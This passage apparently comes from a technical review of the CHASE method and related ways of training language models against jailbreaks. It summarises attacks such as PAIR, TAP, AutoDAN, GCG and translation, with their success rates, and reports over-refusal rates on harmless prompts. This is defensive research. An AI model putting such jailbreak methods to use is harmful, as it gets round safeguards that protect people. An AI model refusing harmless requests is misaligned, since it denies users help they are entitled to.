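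López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, provide a better test. They trained Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation while still answering other questions about politics. A single attempt with a refusal instruction left 8,009 harmful prompts, or 19.88%, without an accepted refusal. The researchers tried two ways of filling the gap:

- **Escalate** retries the same prompt with up to four levels of resampling and stronger instructions. This left only 79 prompts, or 0.20%, without a refusal.
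- **Graft** takes an accepted refusal that doesn't mention any topic and attaches it to the failed prompt.

When the researchers trained the model on the Escalate refusals without harmless examples, its refusal rate on harmless XSTest prompts rose from 2% to 74%. The model had written the training refusals itself, in response to the prompts they were paired with, so over-refusal can occur even when the training data contains no stock refusals or text from other sources.

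Grafted refusals may still make over-refusal worse. When the training set also had harmless examples with answers from another model, the over-refusal rate was 25.2% with grafting and 15.2% without the prompts the model never refused. When Qwen3-8B had written the harmless answers itself, the rates were 4.4% with grafting and 5.2% without those prompts. The source of the harmless answers made more difference than the grafted refusals, although López-Ávila and colleagues caution that their datasets aren't perfectly matched.

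In CHASE, having the defender answer the Alpaca instructions itself might therefore reduce over-refusal more than improving the synthetic refusals would.

### Harmless rewrites with a refusal attached

An attacker model can get an answer by dropping the harmful part of a request. For example, it might turn a request for help forging a prescription into one for a story about a tired pharmacist. If such a rewrite enters the training set, the defender learns to refuse a harmless prompt.

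CHASE's intent judge should give such a rewrite a low score, because a story about a pharmacist wouldn't help anyone forge a prescription. But the judge can be wrong, and its mistakes would be concentrated among the synthetic targets. A good defender answers a harmless rewrite every time, so sampling finds no refusal and another model writes one. Suppose 40 of the 800 rewrites have lost their harmful intent. If the defender never refuses them, all 40 would be among the 163 in the earlier example that need a synthetic refusal. About 25% of the synthetic targets would then have the wrong label, compared with 5% of all rewrites.

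Markasserithodi and colleagues checked the intent judge on 100 prompt-response pairs. Three co-authors rated each response from 0, for an explicit refusal, to 5, for a complete answer. The judge's scores correlated with the average human rating at 0.841, with a mean absolute error of 0.169. If the researchers rescaled the ratings to the judge's range of 0 to 1, that error is a little less than one step on the human scale.

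The raters didn't always agree. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when two raters always agree, was 0.467, 0.484 and 0.702 for the three pairs. The raters had particular trouble with answers that stayed on topic but avoided the question.

The test also doesn't show how well the judge handles the attacker's rewrites. Its prompts came from BeaverTails, and the responses were a mix of model answers, human-written answers and artificial jailbreak answers. Some were plain refusals and others were complete harmful answers. These are easy to tell apart, which raises the correlation. The model answered every rewrite selected for training, so the scores there probably vary less. If the judge's errors stayed the same size while the spread of the true scores halved, the correlation would fall from 0.84 to about 0.61.

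Some of the original requests may be harmless too. BeaverTails labels each prompt and response as a pair, so an ordinary question can appear in an unsafe pair because its response was harmful. Markasserithodi and colleagues say they selected unsafe prompts, but they describe filtering the test set by the dataset's `is_safe` field, which applies to the pair.

The simplest check would be for people to read every rewrite that needs a synthetic refusal, since these are the most likely to have the wrong label. Reading 163 rewrites would take a day or two.

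### The same judge for training and testing

CHASE uses the StrongREJECT rubric to reward the attacker, filter the defender's refusals and measure the final result. Suppose the judge wrongly counts an answer as a refusal when it begins with one and then gives partial help. Such answers would pass the filter, and the defender would learn to write more of them. The final test would also score each one as 0, so the defender would appear safer than it is.

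Synthetic refusals could add to this problem. Markasserithodi and colleagues don't describe any check on them. They call the model that writes the refusals independent but don't say what it is independent of. If the same model also grades the defender, it may miss the same faults both times.

Researchers have tested for shared errors in only one setting, and they found little sign of them. Lee and colleagues used Llama-Guard-3 both to filter their training data and to count harmful answers. When they filtered with a different classifier, WildGuard, Qwen3-8B's safety error rose only from 4.5% to 5.1%. Chen and colleagues had the original version of this model regraded, and its safety error was 5.3% when graded by GPT-6 and 4.9% when graded by people. These tests used public benchmarks rather than rewrites from an attacker trained against the judge, and such rewrites may be better at exploiting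 the judge's mistakes.

### Other sources of refusals

The defender could write the missing refusals itself if instructed to refuse, as in Lee and colleagues' method. Qwen3-8B gave an unsafe answer to only 0.16% of their harmful prompts. When López-Ávila and colleagues had the same model try once per prompt, it failed on 19.88% of the prompts about political manipulation, though their filter required a refusal rather than just a safe answer. The defender might fail even more often on CHASE's rewrites, since the attacker selected them for getting past it, but retries could produce refusals for many of them. The instruction doesn't fix wrong labels, because it applies even to rewrites that have become harmless.

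Another source of artificial refusals is the defender's own refusal of the plain request. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan and colleagues (2025) train a model to respond to a prompt containing jailbreak text as it would to the same prompt without that text. They argue that an old dataset of training answers may follow outdated rules, or may come from a weaker model and reduce a newer one's abilities. Training answers from the current model avoid both problems. CHASE already collects the defender's refusals of plain requests, so using them as training answers for the rewrites would require no other model.

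Africa and Mani (2026) object that consistency training can entrench bad behaviour. If a model gives a harmful answer to the plain request, copying that answer trains it to answer the rewrite harmfully too. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* reports an 8% compliance rate for Llama-3.1-8B, and at that rate 64 of 800 rewrites would get a harmful target. A refusal filter would catch most of these, but it would miss habits such as lecturing the user, and copying would spread those habits to more prompts.

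None of these sources shows the defender when it should answer a prompt that resembles an attack. López-Ávila and colleagues use boundary pairs, which a generator creates by writing a harmful paraphrase of each harmful training prompt and a harmless request on the same topic. Adding these pairs to training reduced refusals of harmless requests in a separate test set from 32.9% to 4.2%, but also reduced refusals of harmful ones from 91.9% to 87.7%. In CHASE, a rewrite that hides a request for forgery in a story about a pharmacy could be paired with a harmless story about the same pharmacy, to show the defender that fiction alone isn't a reason to refuse. These harmless examples would supplement the artificial refusals.

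A trainer could also drop every rewrite without a sampled refusal. López-Ávila and colleagues warn that this silently removes what may be the hardest prompts. It would also remove many mislabelled prompts, and the defender might still learn to refuse the dropped rewrites by training on others with similar framings. Training one defender with the synthetic refusals and one without would show whether they are worth including.

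Chen and colleagues' results suggest that supplying examples of the missing refusals works faster than more reinforcement learning, which could eventually produce them. When they trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO and kept only the answers with the strongest contrast in advantage, 24.3% of the answers to harmful prompts were safe. Adding safe reference answers from Lee and colleagues' training data raised this to 49.7% and lowered the safety error from 5.2% to 2.4%. Refusals of harmless XSTest prompts rose from 10.2% to 14.4%, but fell to 1.2% once the researchers added separate rewards for harmless prompts and a penalty for changing the model's behaviour on them.

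A compromise is to set aside the rewrites the defender never refused, fine-tune it on the refusals it has already produced, and then sample answers to the set-aside rewrites again. If fine-tuning has made refusals more likely on similar prompts, the defender should now generate its own refusals for some of them. People could then read the rewrites it still doesn't refuse and decide which are harmful enough to need a refusal.

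## Each method alone and the two together

Markasserithodi and colleagues argue that both stages are necessary, but report no test of either stage alone on held-out attacks. Their only single-stage result is the 48% refusal rate after GRPO, measured on training rewrites. Their one ablation (an experiment that removes or replaces part of a method) changes where the attacks come from and keeps both stages. The 43.2% reduction on held-out attacks could therefore come mostly from one stage.

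Other researchers have compared reinforcement learning with fine-tuning for safety, mainly on models that reason before they answer. The closest test of combining the two applies both in the same update instead of one after the other.

### Beacon

For each harmful prompt x, Beacon, the method by Chen and colleagues, maximises

J = J_GRPO + λ · (1/T) Σ log π(y*_t | x, y*_<t)

where y* is a safe reference answer of T tokens and λ is 1. The first term is ordinary GRPO. The second is supervised fine-tuning on the reference answer, averaged over its tokens. If all eight sampled answers are equally harmful, the GRPO term contains no safety signal, but the second term still makes the reference answer more likely.

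The reference answers come from the training data of ThinkSafe, Lee and colleagues' method of fine-tuning a model on its own refusals. ThinkSafe alone is therefore close to the supervised half of Beacon, and GRPO alone is close to the other half. But Beacon also has three parts that neither method includes:

- **A filter on the sampled answers.** Beacon sorts the eight answers by advantage and pairs the highest with the lowest, the second highest with the second lowest, and so on. It then drops the pair with the smallest gap and trains on the other six answers.
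- **Separate rewards.** On harmful prompts, only a safety score counts. On harmless ones, the reward is either the safety score or the average of the scores for safety, usefulness and honesty, whichever is lower. A needless refusal with scores of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.8 would get 0.6 instead of 0.9.
- **A penalty on harmless prompts.** This discourages the model from answering them differently from the way it did before safety training.

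Chen and colleagues report the following safety errors, which count needless refusals as well as harmful answers:

| Model | Untrained | GRPO | ThinkSafe | Beacon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 22.6% | 24.9% | 5.1% | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.6% | 15.5% | 4.5% | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 43.7% | 24.7% | 29.5% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 39.1% | 16.1% | 19.1% | 6.3% |

Beacon had the lowest error on all four models. Of the two single methods, ThinkSafe did better on the Qwen models and GRPO did better on the DeepSeek models, so a test on one model, like the one in CHASE, can't show which stage matters more.

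Some results differ greatly between tests. On average, GRPO appears to make Qwen3-4B less safe, but only because its rate of harmful answers on StrongREJECT rose from 8.3% to 32.0%. The rate fell by about six percentage points on HarmBench and nine on WildJailbreak. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B gave harmful answers to 18.8% of HarmBench requests with GRPO and 20.9% with Beacon, but with GRPO it also refused 25.6% of the harmless XSTest prompts, compared with 0.4% with Beacon.

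Beacon also resisted attacks best. Chen and colleagues tested the models with four attacks, PAIR, TAP, AutoDAN and GCG, on 300 harmful requests from HarmBench. GCG uses the model's gradients to find a string of characters that, when added to a request, makes a harmful answer more likely. The attacks succeeded on average 1.3% of the time against Beacon, 6.6% against ThinkSafe and 11.8% against GRPO.

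The GRPO baseline may be weaker than CHASE's first stage. Beacon's own GRPO term has a large entropy bonus, which would also have weakened the baseline if it used the same setting. CHASE lists no entropy bonus. But Beacon's training runs were much longer, with 4,500 steps and 72 answers per step. That makes 324,000 answers per run, about 17 times as many as in CHASE's GRPO stage.

### How much the supervised part contributes

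Chen and colleagues' ablation of Beacon on Qwen3-8B suggests that the supervised loss accounts for some, but not all, of Beacon's advantage.

| Parts added to GRPO | Safety error | XSTest refusals | Safe answers to harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 2.0% | not reported |
| Filter | 5.2% | 10.2% | 24.3% |
| Filter and reference answers | 2.4% | 14.4% | 49.7% |
| Filter, rewards and penalty | 4.7% | 1.6% | 50.4% |
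| Reference answers, rewards and penalty | 5.4% | 1.4% | 50.5% |
| All four | 1.9% | 1.2% | 50.6% |

The filter gave the largest single improvement, cutting the error by about ten points without reference answers. With the other three parts in place, adding the reference answers lowered the error from 4.7% to 1.9%. Without the filter, the error was 5.4%, slightly worse than the 4.5% from ThinkSafe alone. So on this model, adding a supervised loss to reinforcement learning beat fine-tuning alone only when the filter was used too.

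The results in the last column also make it less likely that reference answers are needed to supply missing refusals. Adding them to the filter doubled the share of safe answers, but adding the separate rewards and the penalty also doubled it, without any reference answers.

The ablation figures are inconsistent, however. If the safety error is the average of four tests, an XSTest refusal rate of 14.4% alone contributes 3.6 points, yet the reported error for that row is 2.4%. The row with all four parts does match the average. Either the other rows were calculated differently or some of the numbers are wrong, so differences of one or two points between rows are unreliable.

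Chen and colleagues also include a baseline called SFT+GRPO which, judging by its name, is the closest to a two-stage method. On Qwen3-8B, it had a safety error of 12.5%, better than GRPO's 15.5% but much worse than ThinkSafe's 4.5%. They don't describe the fine-tuning data, the length of each stage or how the stages were combined. If the fine-tuning used ThinkSafe's data, reinforcement learning afterwards undid much of the benefit, but if it used weaker data, the comparison shows little about combining the methods. The baseline also has the same rate of harmful answers, 23.24%, on both HarmBench and WildJailbreak, which could be a coincidence or a copying error.

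### The two methods on the same prompts

In *Beyond SFT*, Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025) compared reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on the same prompts, taken from STAR-1. The fine-tuned models imitated STAR-1's answers for five passes. The reinforcement learning models generated their own answers and learned from a reward model's scores through REINFORCE++, an algorithm that, like GRPO, needs no second network to estimate the value of an answer.

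AttaQ scores how harmless a model's answers to adversarial questions are, from 0 to 1. AIR-Bench measures the share of risky requests that a model refuses. GPQA-Diamond tests graduate-level science, and AIME 2024 is a mathematics competition.

| Model and training | AttaQ | AIR-Bench | GPQA-Diamond | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B, untrained | 0.37 | 0.26 | 49.2% | 46.3% |
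| Fine-tuning | 0.76 | 0.59 | 47.5% | 46.9% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.78 | 0.66 | 49.7% | 49.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 0.73 | 0.40 | 59.5% | 74.2% |
| Fine-tuning | 0.78 | 0.51 | 59.8% | 74.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.81 | 0.58 | 58.3% | 75.2% |

Reinforcement learning had the higher safety scores on both models, but only by 0.02 and 0.03 on AttaQ. The choice of fine-tuning data made a much bigger difference. Qwen3-8B scored 0.78 on AttaQ after training on STAR-1. After training on SafeChain, another safety dataset, it scored 0.49, well below its score before training.

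These results probably understate what fine-tuning could achieve with a model's own answers. The reasoning in STAR-1 comes from DeepSeek-R1. Jia and colleagues found that training on STAR-1 raised the average AttaQ score of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B, which is derived from DeepSeek-R1, by 0.39. It raised the score of IBM's unrelated Granite-4.0-Tiny-Preview by only 0.02, although Granite started from a higher score. The comparison with reinforcement learning therefore changes both the training method and whose answers the model learns from.

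It also doesn't test for needless refusals, which matters because AIR-Bench rewards refusing. Jia and colleagues didn't use targeted jailbreak attacks or train a model with both methods.

Chen and colleagues' results give less support to the idea that reinforcement learning is generally better. On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B, GRPO had a safety error of 24.7%, compared with 38.0% for STAR-1 fine-tuning. The two methods had about the same error on Qwen3-8B, and STAR-1 did better on Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B. GRPO and STAR-1 used different prompts, so this comparison is less controlled than the one by Jia and colleagues.

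### Fine-tuning before reinforcement learning

CHASE puts reinforcement learning first, but training models to reason commonly starts with fine-tuning. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (Kim, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) uses that order in its TARS method. OpenAI's deliberative alignment (2024) had already used reinforcement learning to train models to reason with written safety guidelines, but Kim and colleagues note that OpenAI has not disclosed the details of the procedure.

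TARS begins with a short round of fine-tuning on about 3,600 examples of reasoning and answers that DeepSeek-R1 wrote for harmful prompts. This teaches Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to write out its reasoning before it answers, which it doesn't normally do. The examples don't all need to be safe, because the next stage rewards safe behaviour. That stage runs GRPO on 2,000 prompts, with a safety reward on the harmful ones and a helpfulness reward on the harmless ones.

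Kim and colleagues compared TARS with three other ways of continuing from this kind of warm-up, using the same prompts and similar amounts of compute:

- more fine-tuning, on eight DeepSeek-R1 answers per prompt
- preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers
- reinforcement learning without written reasoning in either stage

They trained each version on five mixtures of prompts, from 10% to 90% harmful, and tested it with GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR and PAP. TARS had the best trade-off between resisting attacks and answering the harmless XSTest prompts. When half the training prompts were harmful, TARS resisted 94.5% of PAIR attacks, compared with 73.0% for further fine-tuning. These figures exclude the few answers in which the model didn't properly close its reasoning.

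The ranking of the other methods depended on the attack. Reinforcement learning without reasoning did better than fine-tuning with reasoning on average over the four attacks and against PAIR, but worse against GCG. A model that reasons first may start writing harmful text in its reasoning and still give a safe answer, whereas everything a model writes without reasoning first is part of its answer.

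Every version had some fine-tuning first, so the experiment shows that reinforcement learning was a better second stage than more fine-tuning, but not how it would do without the warm-up. The extra fine-tuning also used another model's answers, and the defender's own refusals might have worked better.

Kim and colleagues also tried a heavier warm-up, with twice as many passes and a learning rate about three times as high. After reinforcement learning, it gave a worse trade-off than the light warm-up and a narrower range of behaviour across the five mixtures. They attribute this to less varied answers, which leave reinforcement learning with less to explore. Aphale and Liu found a similar effect in coding models. Jia and colleagues found signs of it on mathematics problems, where they measured each model's uncertainty (entropy) after words such as "wait" and "hmm". The average entropy was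 3.12 for the untrained model, 3.00 after reinforcement learning and 2.73 after fine-tuning.

### Which order suits refusal training

None of these studies ran both orders on the same model and data, so the choice depends on less direct arguments.

Fine-tuning first can fix the lack of signal in GRPO. If it raises the chance of a refusal on a rewrite from 1% to 10%, the share of six-answer groups with both refusals and harmful answers rises from 6% to 47%. Reinforcement learning can then strengthen those refusals and, if its prompts include harmless ones, reduce excessive refusals. It also penalises harmful answers, which fine-tuning doesn't do.

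The main argument for running reinforcement learning first is that it lets the defender produce its own refusals for fine-tuning. But a trainer can also get these refusals by instructing the defender to refuse, as ThinkSafe does.

Ending with fine-tuning carries a different risk, because in CHASE it leaves the Alpaca examples as the only direct training against needless refusals. Kim and colleagues' early reinforcement learning runs used only harmful prompts. The reward quickly reached its maximum, the answers became much shorter, and the model began to refuse harmless requests. CHASE's first stage has the same imbalance, although its reward for well-explained refusals may prevent the answers from shrinking.

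In Kim and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs, a larger share of harmful prompts made the model safer but also more likely to refuse. Changing the mixture of prompts made little difference to the models trained by further fine-tuning or preference optimisation. If this holds for other models, a trainer who ends with reinforcement learning can more easily adjust the balance between safety and refusal.

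Beacon uses both signals throughout, so neither has to come first. But it needs a reference answer for every harmful prompt from the start, including prompts that the model never refuses on its own.

### Methods found by automated researchers

The studies so far tested combinations that people had designed. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) let AI agents search for training methods instead. For each of ten problems, including jailbreaks, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed methods, trained a small model for about 30 minutes per method and shared the scores. They weren't allowed to copy answers from a stronger model.

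The target for jailbreaks was Phi-4-mini, a small model from Microsoft. The agents tried to improve its scores on HarmBench and on two sets of attack prompts from JailbreakBench, made with PAIR and GCG. For each test, the researchers calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score a method had closed:

closed = (score − untrained score) / (perfect score − untrained score)

They then took the geometric mean of the three results. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two tests but none on the third would score zero, so the agents couldn't succeed by training against only one kind of attack.

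On jailbreaks, the agents combined safety fine-tuning with editing the model's refusal direction, a direction in the space of hidden states that affects whether the model refuses. Editing it changes refusals without training on new answers. For the fine-tuning, the agents began with supervised fine-tuning and switched to preference optimisation when that scored better.

In its most common form, direct preference optimisation, training minimises

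−log σ(β log[π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log[π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)])

where y_w is the preferred answer, y_l is the rejected one, π_ref is the model before this training, β sets the scale, and σ converts the difference to a number between 0 and 1. For a jailbreak rewrite, y_w could be a refusal and y_l a harmful answer to the same prompt. Preference optimisation could therefore use the harmful answers that CHASE discards during selection.

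The loss in direct preference optimisation depends only on the gap between the two answers, so training can reduce the loss even while both answers become less likely. The probability may then go to other answers, including harmful ones. A researcher who contributed an idea on deception to the same study avoided the method for this reason. The researcher cited work by Razin and colleagues in which it reduced a Llama-3-8B model's refusals from 74.4% to 33.4%. The method also did worse than the alternatives in two of the comparisons above: Chen and colleagues report a safety error of 17.9% on Qwen3-8B, compared with 15.5% for GRPO, and Kim and colleagues' version had a worse trade-off than TARS. The agents' switch is therefore weak evidence that refusal training in general should use direct preference optimisation.

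The top-scoring method for each of the ten problems, including jailbreaks, beat the untrained model on a test that the agents never saw. For jailbreaks, that test was StrongREJECT with an unfamiliar kind of attack. The winning jailbreak method also seems to have made the model worse at following precise instructions. On IFEval, which tests this ability, Chen, Wen and Kirchner report losses of 9.5 to 12.0 percentage points for five problems, including jailbreaks. These losses were within the margin of error, but the check could reliably detect only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points. The jailbreak tests didn't measure needless refusals, so a method that made the model refuse too much could still have won.

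A search like this can find combinations people hadn't thought to try. But it keeps whatever scores best and doesn't show how much fine-tuning and direction editing each contributed.

### The missing experiment

To find out whether CHASE needs both stages, researchers would have to train versions with and without each one, using the same starting model and the same 800 rewrites:

| Version | Reinforcement learning | Fine-tuning |
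|---|---|---|
| Untrained | no | no |
| Reinforcement learning only | yes, for longer | no |
| Fine-tuning only | no | on refusals sampled from the untrained model |
| Both | yes | on sampled and synthetic refusals |
| Both, without synthetic refusals | yes | on sampled refusals only |

The versions should be compared using similar amounts of compute, or the combination might do better only because it trains for longer. CHASE's GRPO stage generates 19,200 answers. If selection draws 16 answers per rewrite, it adds 12,800. The version with only reinforcement learning should then generate the same number of extra answers, which is enough for about one more pass through the prompts.

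The version with only fine-tuning could use the whole budget for sampling, which would give 40 answers per rewrite. If the untrained model refuses each rewrite 5% of the time, this would find at least one refusal for 87% of the rewrites. If it refuses 1% of the time, this would find one for 33%. GRPO must also train on the answers it samples, so giving both methods equal processor time would let the version with only fine-tuning sample even more.

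At a 1% refusal rate, about 535 of the 800 rewrites would still have no refusal. Using synthetic refusals for all of them would turn this version into a test of synthetic refusals, so researchers should run it both with and without them. Versions without synthetic refusals will have fewer training examples, but repeating some of those examples would keep the number of updates equal.

Suppose the average StrongREJECT score is 0.50 for the untrained model, 0.40 after reinforcement learning, 0.35 after fine-tuning and 0.28 after both. The combination beats either stage alone, so both are worth using. But if the separate reductions of 0.10 and 0.15 added up fully, the score would be 0.25, so the stages' effects partly overlap. If fine-tuning alone also reached 0.28, the reinforcement learning stage would be unnecessary, at least for this model. If longer reinforcement learning alone reached 0.28,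 the variance problem would be less serious than Markasserithodi and colleagues argue.

Each version needs several training runs with different random seeds. If scores typically vary by 0.03 between seeds (one standard deviation), a difference between two versions must be at least about 0.07 to be statistically significant with three seeds each, or about 0.04 with five. An experiment with three seeds could therefore easily miss a difference of 0.05. The two combined versions can share one GRPO run per seed, which saves compute and makes the comparison between them more precise.

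Attacks such as PAIR and TAP adapt to the model's answers, so they would need to be rerun against every version. Researchers should report refusal rates as well as StrongREJECT scores, measure needless refusals on XSTest, and use a judge that was not used in training. Recording the share of mixed groups during GRPO and the coverage during selection would show why a stage helped or failed. To compare the two orders, researchers could add a version that fine-tunes on the defender's own instructed refusals before GRPO, with the same budget.

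## How far the robustness reaches beyond the training attacks

For CHASE's main test, Markasserithodi and colleagues applied the five held-out attacks to 100 harmful requests from BeaverTails and 100 from JailbreakBench, a public jailbreak benchmark. The average StrongREJECT score was 0.479 for the original Llama-3.1-8B and 0.272 for the defender after one training cycle, a drop of 43.2%.

The table gives each figure before and after training. The last column is the average score of the answers that weren't refusals, calculated by dividing the overall score by the share of prompts the model answered.

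| Attack | Requests | Refusals | StrongREJECT score | Score per answer given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | BeaverTails | 8% → 15% | 0.629 → 0.451 | 0.68 → 0.53 |
| PAIR | JailbreakBench | 11% → 11% | 0.705 → 0.565 | 0.79 → 0.63 |
| TAP | BeaverTails | 30% → 51% | 0.575 → 0.310 | 0.82 → 0.63 |
| TAP | JailbreakBench | 41% → 66% | 0.501 → 0.229 | 0.85 → 0.67 |
| AutoDAN | BeaverTails | 21% → 57% | 0.618 → 0.304 | 0.78 → 0.71 |
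| AutoDAN | JailbreakBench | 38% → 79% | 0.509 → 0.128 | 0.82 → 0.61 |
| PAP | BeaverTails | 26% → 47% | 0.472 → 0.241 | 0.64 → 0.45 |
| PAP | JailbreakBench | 9% → 43% | 0.646 → 0.298 | 0.71 → 0.52 |
| Translation | BeaverTails | 54% → 69% | 0.091 → 0.079 | 0.20 → 0.25 |
| Translation | JailbreakBench | 92% → 77% | 0.040 → 0.115 | 0.50 → 0.50 |

Scores fell by 46% to 75% under TAP, AutoDAN and PAP, but by only 20% to 28% under PAIR. The average refusal rate rose from 33% to 52%, so the defender still answered about half of the attack prompts.

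### More refusals or weaker answers

The average score is the product of two numbers, the share of prompts answered (a) and the average score of those answers (h). The fall in the score therefore splits into two parts:

fall = (a₀ − a₁)(h₀ + h₁)/2 + (h₀ − h₁)(a₀ + a₁)/2

where 0 marks the original model and 1 the trained one. The first part comes from refusing more often, and the second from giving less useful answers.

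Under AutoDAN on JailbreakBench, more frequent refusals account for 0.293 of the total fall of 0.381, or 77%. Under PAIR on the same benchmark, the model refused 11% of the prompts both before and after training, so the whole drop from 0.705 to 0.565 came from less useful answers. Over all ten rows, more frequent refusals account for about 60% of the fall and less useful answers for about 40%.

Weaker answers are a gain in safety if the defender has become less willing to give details, but they could have other causes. PAIR may have to water a request down further before a more cautious model answers it. The prompts the defender still answers may be ones the original model also answered poorly. The defender also lost 1.92 points on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of general answer quality, so it may write worse answers to everything. Giving both models the same prompts and comparing their answers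 pair by pair would rule out the first two of these other causes.

### Translated requests

On JailbreakBench, the score for translated requests rose from 0.040 to 0.115. Markasserithodi and colleagues attribute this to a slight weakening of safety training across languages, and say that at such a low score the answers contain almost no usable content.

The average over all prompts is low because the defender refused 77 of the 100 requests, not because of what its answers contained. Its 23 answers averaged 0.50, and the judge rated them 4.3 out of 5 for convincingness. The original model gave 8 answers, which also averaged 0.50. So the defender's answers were as useful as the original model's, and there were nearly three times as many of them.

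The training rewrites probably didn't cause the problem, because a defender trained on different attack prompts in the same pipeline had a similar score of 0.124. CHASE's refusals and harmless examples seem to be in English, so training may have tied refusal more closely to English text.

### Training on PAIR prompts instead

Markasserithodi and colleagues tested whether the defender improved because CHASE's attacker writes especially good training prompts, or whether any collection of jailbreaks would have worked. They ran the same two stages with prompts from PAIR in place of their attacker's rewrites. The average score fell by 28.6% with PAIR's prompts and by 43.2% with CHASE's.

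| Attack | Change after training on PAIR prompts | Change after training on CHASE rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | −87%, −72% | −28%, −20% |
| TAP | −9%, −13% | −46%, −54% |
| AutoDAN | −13%, −26% | −51%, −75% |
| PAP | +1%, −8% | −49%, −54% |

Each cell gives BeaverTails first and JailbreakBench second.

The 28.6% figure overstates the PAIR-trained defender's robustness to held-out attacks, because it includes PAIR, which was no longer held out. Without the PAIR rows, its average score fell by only about 9%, compared with 51% for the CHASE defender. Even TAP, which works much like PAIR, got past the PAIR-trained defender almost as easily as before. The defender had apparently learned features specific to its PAIR prompts.

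This is good evidence that the choice of training attacks matters a lot, and that the two stages don't produce broad robustness on their own. Markasserithodi and colleagues go further and argue that an attacker that learns without examples discovers basic framings that many other attacks share. The experiment doesn't test this directly, because it compares CHASE with only one alternative. A varied set of human-written jailbreaks might have worked just as well. Markasserithodi and colleagues also don't report how many PAIR prompts they used or how varied they were.

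Because both defenders went through both stages, the experiment can't show what each stage contributes either.

### Later rounds

Markasserithodi and colleagues trained the attacker and defender for two more rounds. The average score on the five held-out attacks was 66.1% lower than the original model's after the second round and 76.0% lower after the third.

More of this improvement came from refusals. The average refusal rate rose from 52% after one round to 67% and then to about 75%. Under PAIR on JailbreakBench, the rate rose from 11% to 31% and then to 45%, so the model still answered more than half the time. The score on translated JailbreakBench requests barely changed, ending at 0.104, still well above the original 0.040.

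The results for CHASE's own attacker look quite different:

| Round | Rewrites answered | StrongREJECT score | Score per answer given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 0.47 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 62% | 0.24 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 76% | 0.22 | 0.29 |

The attacker got answers more often with each round, even as the defender became better at refusing the five other attacks. But the answers were much less useful. Markasserithodi and colleagues conclude that the attacker could no longer get past the defender while keeping the original request intact.

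If so, many of the later rewrites may have been nearly harmless. Answering them wouldn't be a failure, but they would add mislabelled prompts to the defender's training data. The trend also differs between datasets. From the second round to the third, the attacker's score fell from 0.167 to 0.128 on BeaverTails but only from 0.311 to 0.306 on JailbreakBench.

### Training both sides by reinforcement learning

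Two other methods also train an attacker and a defender against each other, but rely on reinforcement learning to teach the defender to refuse. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) presents Self-RedTeam, in which a single model rewrites a request as the attacker and then answers the rewrite as the defender. WildGuard judges the result, and each update trains both roles. Half of the starting requests are harmless, and the attacker also wins if the defender refuses one of those. The final version adds supervised fine-tuning during the reinforcement learning, using the original model's answers to harmless prompts rather than refusals.

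*MAGIC* uses separate models because, it argues, opposite goals pull shared weights in conflicting directions. It first fine-tunes the attacker on examples of 20 rewriting styles. It then alternates between the two models, freezing one while training the other with GRPO. It uses 15,000 harmful and 15,000 harmless requests, compared with roughly 1,600 prompts in CHASE's first stage.

Both papers prove that the defender would be safe if training reached an equilibrium, a state in which neither the attacker nor the defender can do better by changing its behaviour. In MAGIC's version, the defender gives the highest-reward answer to every possible prompt. Since refusing always earns at least zero and unsafe answers earn less than zero, this defender never gives an unsafe answer. The proof is sound, but it assumes an equilibrium that is hard to reach, because training covers only the prompts that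 the attacker happens to write. "Safe" also means only safe according to the reward model.

Both methods made Llama-3.1-8B, CHASE's starting model, much safer. On the adversarial harmful prompts in WildJailbreak, Self-RedTeam lowered the rate of harmful answers from 67.5% to 21.4%, and MAGIC lowered it from 65.9% to 14.7%. The starting rates differ because the two teams used different judges. MAGIC did this without giving its defender any refusals to copy, so a second stage of fine-tuning isn't always necessary. With more prompts, varied rewrites and harmless examples, reinforcement learning can raise the refusal rate well above the 48% that CHASE reached after its first stage.

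The researchers behind MAGIC also compared the two methods under stronger attacks, using Qwen2.5-7B as the defender, HarmBench requests and GPT-4o as the judge. These are the attack success rates:

| Attack | Untrained | Self-RedTeam | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.6% | 19.4% | 13.4% |
| GCG | 43.9% | 22.5% | 11.3% |
| PAIR | 44.4% | 31.9% | 25.3% |
| TAP | 63.8% | 40.0% | 35.6% |
| AutoDAN | 47.8% | 30.3% | 24.4% |
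| AutoDAN-Turbo | 75.0% | 66.9% | 54.7% |

MAGIC did best against every attack, but AutoDAN-Turbo, a successor to AutoDAN, still succeeded against it more than half the time. Attacks spread over several turns of conversation were even harder to stop. X-Teaming, which plans such conversations and tries ten strategies per request, succeeded on 94.9% of requests against the untrained model and 85.4% against MAGIC.

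These figures don't show how CHASE ranks against the other two, because the defenders, judges and measures all differ. The relative improvements are also inconclusive. Under PAIR, one round of CHASE lowered the average score by 24%, while MAGIC lowered the success rate by 43%. Under AutoDAN, the reductions were 62% for CHASE and 49% for MAGIC.

### Does the attacker need to keep learning?

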